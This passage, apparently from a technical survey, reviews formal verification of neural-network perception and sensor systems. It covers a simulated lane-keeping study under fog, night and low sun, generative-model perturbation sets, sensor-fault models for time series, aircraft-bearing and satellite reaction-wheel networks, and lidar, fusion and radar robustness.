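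The team rendered the clear view and each degraded view from the same positions, which they call poses. On the arterial, low sun changed the picture more than any other condition, because the terrain shaded the whole road. At night the simulator switched on the car's headlights, which brightened about a quarter of the pixels.

### From lane width to a steering tolerance

A verifier can bound the steering output, but the safety requirement is that the car stays in its lane. Ghalan and colleagues convert one into the other as follows:

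1. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, including its mirrors. A centred car can therefore move (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres sideways before it leaves the lane.
2. For small angles, a constant steering error Δδ turns the car at a rate of (v/L)Δδ, where v is the speed and L = 3.005 metres is the distance between the axles. After t seconds, the heading is wrong by (v/L)Δδ·t.
3. The car drifts sideways at v times its heading error. Adding up this drift over T seconds gives a sideways distance of y = v²T²Δδ/(2L).
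4. Setting y to 0.668 metres and T to 1.85 seconds gives Δδ = 2 · 3.005 · 0.668 / (8.94² · 1.85²) = 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees.
5. The network expresses steering as a fraction of 70 degrees (1.222 radians), so the tolerance is 0.0147/1.222 = 0.0120.

T, the time a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane, is the weakest number in this derivation. The team fitted it on the highway, from the steering bias at which laps began to fail, and reused it unchanged on the arterial. They report that every highway verdict holds over a range of T whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end. The range includes 1.5 seconds, a typical human reaction time to a surprise. But the tolerance depends on the square of T and would be 52 per cent larger at 1.5 seconds, which matters for some of the arterial results.

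The derivation also treats the whole 0.668 metres as available for error caused by the disturbance. But the arterial networks already strayed up to about 0.4 metres from the lane centre in clear conditions, which leaves less room for error caused by fog.

### Driving compared with proof

The verifier checked one pose every eight control steps, or about every 14 metres. At each pose it bounded the difference in steering between the blended image and the clear one. The team used CROWN and split the range of s into 16 pieces to tighten the bounds. With only four pieces, the bound in one case was 1.07 times the tolerance.

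They then averaged the differences over the lap. A case counts as proved if the average stays between −0.0120 and 0.0120 for every choice of strengths s. The strength at each pose is independent of the others, so the worst average is the average of the worst differences at each pose, and the verifier can handle the poses separately. The arterial had 133 poses, so testing ten strengths at each would mean 10^133 combinations. The proof covers all of these and every strength in between, and takes a few minutes on a GPU, about as long as driving one test case in the simulator.

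The table compares the proofs with the laps the car drove at full strength. Each distance is the farthest the centre of the car strayed from the centre of the lane. The limit is 0.67 metres.

| Road | Condition | Clear-trained: driving | Clear-trained: proof | Mixed-trained: driving | Mixed-trained: proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | clear | 0.28 m | trivial | 0.12 m | trivial |
| Highway | fog | 0.40 m | proved | 0.11 m | proved |
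| Highway | night | left lane | not proved | 0.26 m | proved |
| Highway | low sun | left lane | not proved | 0.16 m | proved |
| Arterial | clear | 0.42 m | trivial | 0.40 m | trivial |
| Arterial | fog | left lane | not proved | 0.59 m | not proved |
| Arterial | night | left lane | not proved | 0.30 m | not proved |
| Arterial | low sun | left lane | not proved | 0.67 m | proved |

The clear cases are trivial because they compare the clear image with itself. In the other 12, the verification result matched the driving result ten times, and no network that left its lane passed verification. This is encouraging for a method that needed no extra driving. But the highway cases are weaker evidence than the arterial ones because the team had chosen T on the highway.

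The verifier proved the mixed-trained network safe in low sun on the arterial, even though the network used the whole lane budget there. At night the network used less than half the budget, but the proof failed. The criterion measures only how much the disturbance changes the steering, so it does not reliably indicate how close the car comes to the edge of the lane.

### The worst fog was not the thickest

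On the highway, no strength was worse than the full condition. On the arterial, Ghalan and colleagues found that the worst strength was in the middle of the range for several cases. For the clear-trained network in fog, the average steering error was 0.69 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.01 times at s = 0.41. In low sun, it was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at s = 0.60. Both cases would have passed a check of only the full conditions. The researchers conclude that the failures lay between the test cases and that they found them by verifying the whole family.

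A peak at s = 0.41 can't explain these two failures. In both cases the car left its lane on every attempted lap, and it drove those laps at full strength (s = 1), where the average error was within the tolerance. The clear-trained network in low sun on the highway seems to show the same pattern. So in three of the five driving failures, the condition in which the car failed would have met the criterion. The proof agrees with the driving results only because the family also contains images with larger errors.

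Averaging over the lap could explain the discrepancy. Suppose the steering is wrong by five times the tolerance at 20 consecutive poses, about 290 metres of road, and correct at the other 113. The average error is 5 · 20/133 = 0.75 times the tolerance, which passes. But by the team's formula, an error of five times the tolerance carries a centred car out of its lane in 1.85/√5 = 0.83 seconds. Errors to the left on one bend can also cancel errors to the right on the next in the average. Another possible cause is that a drifting car sees the road from positions where the team captured no pictures.

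Ghalan and colleagues switched to averaging because their first method, using the worst single frame, rejected networks that drove cleanly and ranked two cases in the wrong order. An average over about two seconds would fit the derivation better than either method, but the poses are 1.6 seconds apart, which is too sparse for that.

Nobody has yet tested driving at the intermediate strengths, which the team leaves for later work. The fog result is also very close to the limit. With T = 1.84 instead of 1.85, the error at s = 0.41 would be just within the tolerance. The low-sun result is less sensitive to T, and its error would still be 1.23 times the tolerance at T = 1.5. CARLA can render thinner fog, so a few laps in it would show whether the weakness found with the blend is real.

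### Two clean drives without a proof

The mixed-trained network drove the arterial cleanly in fog and at night, but the verifier proved neither case because the property was false in both, not because its bounds were loose. The team found patterns of varying fog or darkness strength along the road that raised the average error to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. These failures did not appear in simulated laps because each lap uses one strength for the whole road, and no single strength pushed the error above the tolerance.

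A varying strength is reasonable for fog, because real fog comes in patches, though it would hardly form the worst possible pattern for the steering. It makes little sense for night, because a road can't switch between day and night every 14 metres. Both errors would also be within the tolerance at T = 1.5. A more realistic set would limit how much s can change from one pose to the next. The calculation already gives a bound for each of the 16 pieces at each pose, so a program could search these bounds for the worst sequence without large jumps in s.

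Ghalan and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the roads themselves, since road type and geometry are ODD attributes in ISO 34503. The arterial's tightest corners have a radius of 22 to 27 metres, compared with 45 to 63 metres on the highway. The team ruled out some other explanations, for example by training 16 more mixed-condition networks for the arterial, in two widths and with different random starting points. None passed a stricter driving test. Still, two roads are too few to show which attribute is responsible.

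### Three attempts that failed

Before settling on rendered pairs, the team tried Koschmieder's formula. It reproduced CARLA's fog fairly well, explaining about 85 per cent of the variation in pixel values on the road (R² = 0.848). But the steering changed far more in the formula's fog than in the rendered fog. Formulas for night failed in the same way. Engineers therefore need to compare the network's outputs on the modelled and the actual condition, as well as checking that the disturbance model looks right to a person or by a pixel statistic.

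The team also tried real photographs from ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, which pairs each picture in bad conditions with a clear picture of the same scene. The two pictures were taken on separate drives, so the camera is never in exactly the same place and other things in the scene have changed. If the camera was half a metre further left on the second drive, blending the two pictures produces two sets of lane markings side by side, and a network that steers badly on the result may still steer well in fog.

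Rain failed for a different reason. CARLA draws it with random elements that change over time, so two renderings of the same rain from the same pose differ. A line between a clear image and a rainy one covers only one arrangement of the drops. A usable set would need extra parameters for the drops' positions, or a noise term large enough to include the drops.

### Exact pairs and operational data

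The blend needs two pictures that differ only in the weather. A moving vehicle can't return to exactly the same position in fog with everything else unchanged, but a simulator can produce both pictures. However, simulated pictures lack the real lens, sensor and scenery of operational data, and EASA prefers operational data for testing.

The failed fog formula resembled CARLA's fog but still produced the wrong steering. CARLA's fog may differ from real fog in a way that affects steering just as much, and Ghalan and colleagues did not test for this. Their proofs concern how four networks behave in CARLA's weather.

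A camera on a fixed mast beside a taxiway would partly solve this by recording real fog and real clear air from the same position, but traffic and shadows would change, and the pictures would not show the view from a taxiing aircraft. Another partial solution is to keep the real clear picture and generate only the degraded one, so that at least one end of the blend is operational data. Engineers would then have to show that the network responds to generated fog as it does to real fog. Unmatched recordings from foggy days could help, because engineers can compare error rates over many pictures without matching them one by one.

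### Generative models as perturbation sets

A generative model is a network G that turns a few numbers into an image. Some of these numbers can have a fixed meaning, such as the camera's position, while the others, called latent variables, represent whatever else varied in the training images. Engineers connect G to the network under test, and the verifier treats the two as a single network. It searches over G's inputs instead of the pixels, so the perturbation set is every image that G can produce from inputs in the permitted range.

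The wildfire study by Refaeli and colleagues has a simple example, a network that imitates blur. They could compare the network with the manufacturer's blur function, but there is no such reference for weather.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to a network that guides a taxiing Cessna along a runway. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. In a GAN, a generator learns to make pictures that a second network can't distinguish from the training pictures. This generator's inputs were the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two latent variables. The team then trained a simpler ReLU network, better suited to the verifier, to imitate the generator.

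This approach needs only a record of where the aircraft was for each training picture, not paired pictures, and operational recordings could also provide that record. The result also covers more than local robustness. Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering in each, and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next. If the aircraft starts anywhere across the runway's width with a heading error below 10 degrees, the set of states it can reach shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre line.

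The guarantee applies only to pictures that the generator can make. The generator often produced unnatural pictures when its latent variables were near their limits of −1 and 1, so Katz and colleagues narrowed the range to between −0.8 and 0.8. Narrowing the range can also remove realistic pictures from the proof. To measure what was missing, they used the verifier to find the generated picture closest to each training picture. This exposed a faulty version of the generator that seemed to draw only the stretches of runway between the centre-line dashes. A proof using that version would have left out every view of a dash. However, the measure only compares the generator with its own training data, which came from one 200-metre stretch of runway. They leave other weather and times of day for later work.

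Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, made this method less conservative by joining several steps of the control loop into one large network. On the taxiing problem, the earlier method's final set of reachable states was 175 per cent larger than theirs. They also verified an emergency braking system whose images had 24 times as many values, for which the earlier method could not prove any state safe. They state that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

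Latent variables are also hard to relate to an ODD. The generator in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) has ten, meant to capture lighting, road texture and other surroundings together. An engineer can't look up which values correspond to a sun elevation of 5 degrees. The generated images are also only 8 by 16 pixels.

### Learned fog around one image

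Wu and colleagues' approach is closer to local robustness. Their generator takes an image x and a latent vector z, and produces a varied version of x. The perturbation set contains every version produced by a z of length at most δ. They selected 100 correctly classified images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and allowed 20 minutes per proof. The table shows how many images they verified.

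| Variation | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The fog proofs fail much sooner, but the rows aren't directly comparable. The generator scales δ differently for each image and each type of variation, so δ = 0.5 doesn't correspond to a fixed visibility in metres. Some of the failures may also be timeouts.

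Most image generators end in a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that verifiers built for ReLUs can't represent exactly. Wu and colleagues enclose the sigmoid between straight lines and search for a counterexample. If the counterexample is false under the real function, they add tighter lines around that point and search again.

Their results also show that testing on generated images is a poor substitute for a proof. Two classifiers trained by different methods to recognise digits had nearly the same accuracy on images from a generator that slants the digits (78.7 and 79.5 per cent), but their verified rates at δ = 0.1 were 37.0 and 73.8 per cent.

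A counterexample can show that the generator is unrealistic, but a successful proof produces no image to inspect. If the generator never learned to draw dense fog, the proof may succeed for that reason alone, and the result would not show it. Wu and colleagues want people to check the generated variations as well as the counterexamples. Learning to vary a given image again requires matching pictures, such as the same street at different times of day, which Wu and colleagues note may be costly to collect.

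### Skipping the picture, or modelling the scene

A more realistic generator is usually a larger network, which makes verification harder. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, measured this on a face classifier with 100 properties about turning the head. The verifier proved 61 of them with a small generator in front of the classifier. With the largest generator, which produced the most realistic pictures, it proved none and left 58 undecided.

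Their alternative avoids generating pictures during the proof. They attach an invertible layer to the features that the classifier computes partway through, and define the set of variations in the space behind that layer. One such set is the line between the codes of two pictures. It resembles the pixel blend, but its midpoint is meant to represent a half-turned head instead of two overlaid heads. The verifier works backwards through the invertible layer and then forwards through the rest of the classifier, skipping the early layers. On the same task, the method proved 88 to 99 properties, each in about three seconds or less. It also worked on much deeper networks, including a traffic-sign classifier.

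The drawback is that the classifier's own early layers help to define what the proof covers. The proof does not cover a real foggy picture whose features lie off the line, and engineers can inspect the covered set only by decoding samples from it. For the faces, the classifier still misclassified only 34 per cent of the counterexamples after decoding, although a short search nearby found a valid one in every case. Hanspal and Lomuscio tested changes of pose, viewpoint and facial attributes, but not weather.

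Another approach replaces the learned generator with a model of the scene. *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses two techniques that reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from ordinary pictures, and passes bounds through the rendering calculation. The inputs are physical quantities, such as the camera's position and angle. For a camera circling a model aeroplane, the paper divides the circle into 62,832 small arcs and proves a classifier correct on 74.5 per cent of them, while sampling found no error on 96 per cent. Part of this gap arises because the method bounds each pixel separately and loses the relationships between neighbouring pixels. The calculation took 19 hours.

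These proofs assume that the reconstruction matches the real scene, and the experiments vary only the camera. However, a reconstruction contains the distance to every surface, which an ordinary photograph lacks. Engineers could therefore build one from operational recordings and use Koschmieder's formula to add fog to views from any position. They would first have to check whether that fog affects the network as real fog does, because the formula failed this test in CARLA.

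## Time series, lidar and radar, and the processing in front of the network

A reading from a temperature or pressure sensor has a physical meaning that a single pixel lacks. If the data sheet gives an error of half a degree, the perturbation set lets the reading vary by half a degree, which completes the conversion from ODD to input values. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) of Collins Aerospace therefore separates networks with a "simple" ODD, meaning a few sensor values with known ranges, from those that process images. He suggests that simple networks could qualify even for the most critical aircraft functions, but that complex ones can't yet meet the objectives.

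Collins tried the verifier Marabou on a Boeing collision avoidance network. The analysis showed that the aircraft always turns away from another aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

Recordings over time are harder because they are larger. For example, 17 sensors read 30 times give 510 input values. In many systems, the network also receives only averages, spectra or histograms that a program computes from the readings, so a disturbance of the signal passes through that program before it reaches the network.

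### Drift, gain errors and lost readings

Let xₖ be the recorded reading at time step k and yₖ the altered one. The common sensor faults have short formulas:

| Fault | Formula | Free settings |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | yₖ = xₖ + nₖ | one per reading |
| Constant offset | yₖ = xₖ + b | b |
| Drift | yₖ = xₖ + a·k | a |
| Gain error | yₖ = (1 + g)xₖ | g |
| Isolated lost readings, each replaced by the one before | yₖ = (1 − sₖ)xₖ + sₖxₖ₋₁, with sₖ = 0 or 1 | one per reading |

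All of these are linear in their settings, so engineers can put them in a new layer in front of the network, as with brightness. For lost readings, each sₖ is either 0 or 1, and if 3 of 300 readings are missing, there are about 4.5 million possible patterns. Engineers can instead let each sₖ take any value from 0 to 1. This adds some signals that can't occur, but a single proof then covers every pattern of isolated losses. Software that deletes a missing reading and closes the gap is harder to handle, because every later reading moves to a different input.

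Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, applied noise to the inputs of two networks used for maintenance. One estimates the charge of a lithium-ion battery from 30 readings each of five quantities, including voltage, current and temperature. The estimate had to stay within 5 per cent of the true charge. With noise in one quantity, the verifier NNV proved this at all 100 time steps tested, even when the noise was 10 per cent of the mean value. With noise in all five, it proved it at all 100 steps with 1 per cent noise and at none with 2.5 per cent.

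The drop is abrupt partly because the 100 time steps are consecutive. If the window moves one step at a time, neighbouring inputs share 29 of their 30 readings, so they tend to pass or fail together. For noise in a single quantity, disturbing only the last reading gave the same verified rate as disturbing all 30, and verification took 0.7 seconds per property instead of 21.

The other network predicts how long a turbofan engine will last, and its prediction had to be within 10 units of the true remaining life. With noise in a single reading, the verified rate was 13 per cent at all three noise levels. Pal and colleagues also measured how much of each output range overlapped the permitted range, and the average was again 13 per cent. The verified time steps, which overlap fully, account for all of that average, so the ranges did not overlap at the other 87 time steps. The network was therefore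 wrong at those steps even without noise, and the verified rate mostly measures accuracy. Comparing the output with the network's own prediction at the recorded point, instead of the true remaining life, would have separated robustness from accuracy.

For the engine, the team left out the case of noise in all 17 quantities at all 30 time steps because it required too much computation. They argue that such noise is unlikely in industry. That is reasonable for a fault that affects every sensor at once, but ordinary measurement noise is present in every reading. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues have since added the time-series method to the latest version of NNV (*NNV3*, 2026).

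### Remaining life of an aircraft bearing

EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a similar network in the ForMuLA project (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), which published its report in April 2023. The network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment, for maintenance on the ground. Its input is a time window of measurements from several sensors. In this field, software often condenses a raw signal such as vibration into a "condition indicator" before passing it to a network.

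Ladner and colleagues describe the properties as they appear in the verifier competition, which still includes three versions of the network:

| Property | Requirement | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | the predicted life stays within a tolerance | 2 to 16 input values, each by 5 to 40 per cent |
| Monotonicity | the predicted life does not rise when an indicator of wear gets worse | shifts of 5 to 20 per cent |
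| "If-then" | the predicted life lies in an expected range | whole input ranges, with no data point |

The competition calls the first property robustness, but Cofer, like EASA, calls it stability.

Monotonicity is useful because it requires no choice of output tolerance. A bearing that shows more wear should not get a longer predicted life. But the local version compares each shifted input only with the recorded one. Suppose the network predicts 100 hours at the recorded point, 80 hours after a 10 per cent shift and 95 hours after a 20 per cent shift. No prediction exceeds 100, so the property may hold, yet the predicted life rises by 15 hours as the bearing gets worse. Ruling this out requires comparing all pairs of inputs, using two copies of the network in one property. Pal and colleagues checked monotonicity for their engine by fitting a straight line to successive output bounds, but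 individual predictions can still rise even if that line falls.

Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, explain how the Collins team replaced each global property it wanted to verify with a set of local properties at the test data points. The team then combined bound propagation with a search for counterexamples by simulation, much as Airbus did for its stress predictor. Kirov and colleagues leave for later work how well the local properties approximate the global one, so a high verified rate is evidence for the global property but not proof of it.

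EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of the agency's objectives. It also says the tools need further development, particularly for networks with many inputs. In the stability properties, for example, at most 16 values vary while the rest of the window stays fixed. In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) released the networks, test data and property generator, so others can test wider disturbances. EASA passed the findings to its MLEAP research project, launched in May 2022.

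### A satellite's reaction wheels

A reaction wheel is a disk that an electric motor spins inside a satellite to change where the satellite points. Its bearings wear out, and nobody can replace them in orbit. Longuet and colleagues, from Thales and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, studied software that detects four types of anomaly in these wheels, A to D, each with three levels of urgency.

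The software receives the spin rate ωₖ and the friction torque fₖ at each time step. Even the friction is not a direct measurement but an estimate from the motor's total torque. The software assumes that

fₖ = dₖ·sign(ωₖ) + v·ωₖ + noise,

where dₖ is the dry friction between solid surfaces and v is the friction coefficient of the lubricant. It then works as follows:

1. It fits this formula to a short moving window of readings. Where the fit becomes poor, the dry friction has probably jumped, so a new interval begins.
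2. It estimates d and v for each interval by linear regression.
3. It compares the average d and v with fixed thresholds, which identify anomaly B and the most urgent level of A.
4. It calculates the change in d from each interval to the next and counts the changes by size in two histograms. Increases followed by a decrease of about the same size go into the histogram for anomaly C, and the remaining changes go into the one for D.
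5. Two networks, each with one hidden layer of 10 ReLU neurons, classify the histograms. Each network reports no anomaly or one of three urgency levels.
6. Further thresholds separate the remaining cases into normal wheels and the milder levels of A.

On validation data, the software detected every case of C and D. It was less precise about urgency and rated 19 per cent of D2 cases as D3.

Experts on the wheels helped to choose six perturbations of the time series: Gaussian, uniform and Poisson noise, a linear trend that represents a degrading sensor, amplitude scaling, and missing data. To compare their strengths, the team used the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels,

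SNR = 10·log₁₀(power of the signal / power of the change),

where power means the average of the squared values. A higher SNR means a weaker disturbance. Scaling the signal by a fraction g produces a change of g times the signal, so its SNR is −20·log₁₀(g), which is 34 dB for 2 per cent and 20 dB for 10 per cent.

The team tested scaling at SNRs down to 20 dB, and the noises and the trend down to 35 dB, where the typical change is 1.8 per cent of the signal. Below these limits, the classifier was never robust. Missing data has no SNR, because there is nothing to subtract from the original, so the team removed between 0.1 and 50 per cent of the readings.

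The networks performed much better under uniform noise than under Gaussian or Poisson noise of similar SNR, possibly because uniform noise has no outliers. Under strong Poisson noise, the risk of missing an anomaly rose to 100 per cent. The linear trend did not change the results radically, and for most classes neither did missing data. The processing probably explains much of the missing-data result, because linear regression can still give a good estimate from half of the readings.

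Scaling by more than 2 per cent strongly affected the classification, apparently because it can move events between histogram bins. If the friction jumps by 0.99 units and the gain rises by 2 per cent, the program records 1.01 units, and the whole event may move to the next bin. More urgent cases of anomaly C tend to have larger jumps, so a gain error can turn one urgency level into another. The network was quite robust to scaling when Longuet and colleagues counted only whether it still detected the anomaly, whatever its urgency. When detection failed, missed anomalies were more likely than false alarms.

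### Ten copies and an envelope

A complete proof would start from every permitted version of the time series, calculate every histogram that could result, and show that the network assigns the original class to each one. The team could not calculate every possible histogram, because the processing is a Python program with complex calculations and they know of no tool that can compute its set of possible outputs. Marabou also needed a lower and an upper limit for each histogram bin.

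They approximated the set instead. For each time series, perturbation and strength, they made ten perturbed copies and ran the processing on each. The lowest and highest values in each bin formed an envelope, which they searched with Marabou for a histogram that the network would classify differently. The network had only 10 hidden neurons, and the search always reached a definite answer.

A small example shows what is wrong with the envelope. Suppose the program sorts ten friction changes into three bins, and three perturbed copies give the shares

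(0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3).

In the envelope, the first bin ranges from 0.4 to 0.5, the second from 0.2 to 0.4 and the third from 0.2 to 0.3. The envelope therefore contains (0.4, 0.2, 0.2), which can't occur because it accounts for only eight of the ten changes. But a fourth copy might give (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), which lies outside the envelope.

Longuet and colleagues acknowledge both faults. They found in experiments that the envelope changed little beyond ten copies, and they consider it a rather good approximation. But if a bin's value varies continuously and the copies are independent, an eleventh copy has a 2/11 (18 per cent) chance of falling outside the range of the first ten in that bin alone. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would take 199 copies. Histogram values often repeat, which lowers the risk, but a histogram has many bins, and any of them can exceed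 its range. Because scaling is not random, the team varied its strength instead, for example from half the maximum to the maximum. The resulting envelope may exclude weaker changes and even the original histogram.

A successful Marabou run proves that the network gives the original class to every histogram in the envelope, but not that the software does so for every permitted version of the time series. Some versions may produce histograms outside the envelope, and others may cross a threshold in step 3 and never reach the network. A counterexample is also limited, because there may be no real signal that produces that histogram. The usual method uses a set that is, if anything, too large, which can make a proof fail but can't make it false. This envelope can include impossible histograms and also omit possible ones, so the verified rates measure the networks' sensitivity and don't guarantee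 the behaviour of the whole chain.

Part of the processing could probably go into the verifier. If the interval boundaries and the spin rates stay fixed, linear regression makes each estimate of d a weighted sum of the friction readings, which is what a network layer computes. The histogram is harder because an event jumps from one bin to the next. Overlapping bins would avoid the jump by letting an event's share fall gradually with its distance from the centre of the bin. For an event of size z and a bin with centre c and half-width w, that share is

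[ReLU(z − c + w) − 2·ReLU(z − c) + ReLU(z − c − w)] / w,

which any verifier for ReLU networks can handle. The developers would have to retrain the networks on the new histograms, and the detection of interval boundaries would still need a solution.

Another part of the study avoids the problem by starting from the histogram. The team looked for simple conditions on the histogram that guarantee the network's answer, whatever the original signal. For level C1, every bin must lie within the range seen in C1 cases, and the sum of each bin's value times its position must be between 1.32 and 1.83. Marabou proved that the network classifies every such histogram as C1. The team found similar conditions for C3 and for the absence of C, but not for C2 or for any level of D. The condition on the sum excluded 11 per cent of the C1 histograms in the data, 1.3 per cent of those without C and none of those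 for C3.

A satellite could check these conditions in flight on the histogram it has just calculated. If they hold, the proof applies to that histogram, even if nobody knows how noise passes through the Python program. But the check can't show that the histogram describes the wheel correctly.

### Lidar: rotating and moving points

A lidar measures distances with laser beams and produces a point cloud, an unordered list of positions in space. PointNet, a common type of network for such data, applies the same small network to every point and then takes the maximum of each feature over all the points, so its output does not depend on their order.

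Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*, presented 3DCertify, the first verifier for point cloud networks. Rotation is easier to handle here than in images because each point moves along an arc of a circle and no neighbouring pixels have to be blended. 3DCertify replaces the arc with a straight line and adds a guaranteed error bound. For a point at distance r from the axis and a rotation of up to φ radians either way, the error is at most rφ²/2. When the verifier splits the range into 2-degree pieces, φ is 1 degree, or 0.017 radians, and the error is at most 0.015 per cent of r.

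3DCertify proved that 95.7 per cent of correctly classified 64-point objects were robust to rotations of up to 60 degrees either way about the vertical axis. For rotations of up to 5 degrees about all three axes, it proved 58.7 per cent robust. Splitting the range of rotations into pieces soon takes too much computation, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of axes.

Taking the maximum over all points causes most of the difficulty. Without splitting, the verified rate for rotations of 3 degrees fell from 93.5 per cent with 64 points to 37.1 per cent with 1,024. Training matters even more when each point can move independently, by about 1 per cent of the object's size. Compared with ordinary training, certified training on 64 points raised the verified rate from zero to 91.4 per cent but lowered accuracy from 85.7 to 77.6 per cent. With 2,048 points, certified training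 gave a verified rate of 94.9 per cent.

These networks are simpler than those in vehicles. Each cloud contains a single object, such as a table or an aeroplane, and Lorenz and colleagues left out PointNet's T-Nets, components that improve accuracy but are difficult to bound. *TPC* (2022) reports higher rates with randomised smoothing, which runs the network on many randomly altered copies of an input and combines the answers. For rotations of 2 degrees about three axes, it certified 81.4 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for a version of 3DCertify. TPC's guarantee is not certain but holds with 99.9 per cent confidence, and it applies only to the smoothed network, which must also process the altered copies in operation.

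### Range errors, reflectivity and rain

*On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* (2024) takes its disturbances from the documentation of real lidars. These include range errors of up to 10 centimetres, errors that grow with distance, and noise in reflectivity, the strength of the returned light. The study tests detectors under these disturbances but gives no formal proofs.

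Range errors would be simple to model for verification. A lidar measures the direction of each beam much more accurately than the distance, so a range error nᵢ moves a point at distance rᵢ in direction uᵢ to (rᵢ + nᵢ)uᵢ. This is linear in nᵢ, with one free variable per point instead of three, and the limit on nᵢ can grow with rᵢ. If the network also receives each point's reflectivity, that value can have its own limits. Nobody appears to have published proofs for a lidar network with disturbances to either range or reflectivity.

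PointNet also allows a simple bound when points are missing. If a feature has the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 at three points, losing any one point leaves a maximum between 0.7 and 0.9. In general, after losing any m points, each feature's maximum is at least its original (m + 1)th largest value. However, this bound can fail if the processing moves the remaining points. In the 3DCertify experiments, the processing centres each object and scales it to fit a sphere of radius 1, so losing one point can move all the others. A stray reflection twice as far out as the rest would shrink the object to about half its size.

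Rain would require all of these at once, because drops produce false points, block beams and weaken the returned light. Heavier rain strengthens all three effects, but no published work seems to translate a rainfall rate in millimetres per hour into a perturbation set for a lidar network. Many lidar detectors for driving add a further obstacle by first sorting the points into a grid of boxes or vertical columns. A point near a border can change cells after moving a millimetre, which causes the same kind of jump as in the satellite's histograms.

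Researchers still measure the robustness of these detectors by testing. *Hi-ALPS* (2025) tests six detectors by shifting, removing and adding points. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that detectors that group points into vertical columns resist small shifts well but are vulnerable to added points, which suggests they may perform poorly in rain. Verification tools also lag behind. For example, the network types that Tumlin and colleagues list for NNV3 do not include point-cloud networks.

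### Camera and lidar together

When a vehicle combines a camera with a lidar, one physical change affects both inputs. If the car ahead turns by 10 degrees, it turns in the image and in the point cloud. Separate perturbation sets for the two sensors would also include cases in which the car turns in only one of the inputs.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, keep the two together by letting a single number control both inputs. They rotated the car ahead, or moved it further away, in CARLA. Their guarantee uses randomised smoothing, with the median of the outputs over many noisy copies, and different noise levels σ₁ for the image and σ₂ for the points. They sample the rotation or distance on a fine grid. If no permitted image is further than M₁ from a sampled one, and no permitted point cloud further than M₂, then the median confidence anywhere in the range is at least the lowest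 value, over all samples, of the confidence at percentile

Φ(−√(M₁²/σ₁² + M₂²/σ₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each M is half of its σ, this is the 24th percentile. When that value is above the detection threshold of 0.8 at every sample, the smoothed system detects the car throughout the range.

Under rotation, the best results were 100 per cent for certified detection and 53 per cent for certified overlap between the predicted and the true box. These were 25 and 53 percentage points higher than the results for single-sensor detectors, which therefore had no certified overlap in that comparison.

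The result depends on how M₁ and M₂ are found. Huang and colleagues assume that, within each small grid step, the largest change in the image or point cloud occurs at the ends of the step. They checked this by experiment but did not prove it. The method needs only the altered inputs, not a formula for them, so it could in principle handle simulated rain if the same setting always produces the same rain.

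### Radar

A radar network usually receives an image computed from the signal. In a micro-Doppler system, which recognises people or objects by their movements, the image shows how the echo's frequency shift changes over time. *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification* (2024) found that such networks are somewhat sensitive to small shifts in time and much more sensitive to shifts in frequency. Deliberately altered inputs reduced accuracy to zero unless the networks had been trained on such inputs.

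These are test results, and there seems to be no published formal verification of a radar network. The first stage of radar processing is normally a Fourier transform, which is linear, so a verifier could include it as a layer. The next stage takes the magnitude √(a² + b²) of each complex value a + bi. This function is smooth away from zero, and linear bounds can enclose it.

Radar processing can also make a network more robust. The study's most reliable classifiers used a second transform over time and discarded the phase. Delaying a repeating signal changes only the phase of its Fourier transform, so the magnitudes stay the same and any network that receives them is robust to the delay. A real recording does not repeat perfectly, and a delay brings new samples into one end of the window, so a proof would still have to bound their effect.

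## How large a perturbation to allow and how much the output may change

A verifier takes as given how far the input may vary and how much the output may change. A small change in either limit can greatly alter the result. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) tested a runway detector at several levels of pixel noise and proved the property for 97 per cent of the images at a noise level of 0.0004, but for only 28 per cent at 0.0008. An engineer who chose the limit after seeing such results could report almost any verified rate. EASA's guidance rules that out, so developers have to set the limit in advance and justify it.

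### Where an input limit can come from

| Source | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data sheet or calibration | noise, offset and gain error of the sensor | leaves out weather, dirt and light |
| Operational recordings | how much brightness, contrast or blur varies in use | contain few rare conditions |
| Expert judgement | a limit where nobody has measurements | hard for others to check |
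| Human perception | the point at which people start to get the answer wrong | may be far from what the ODD contains |

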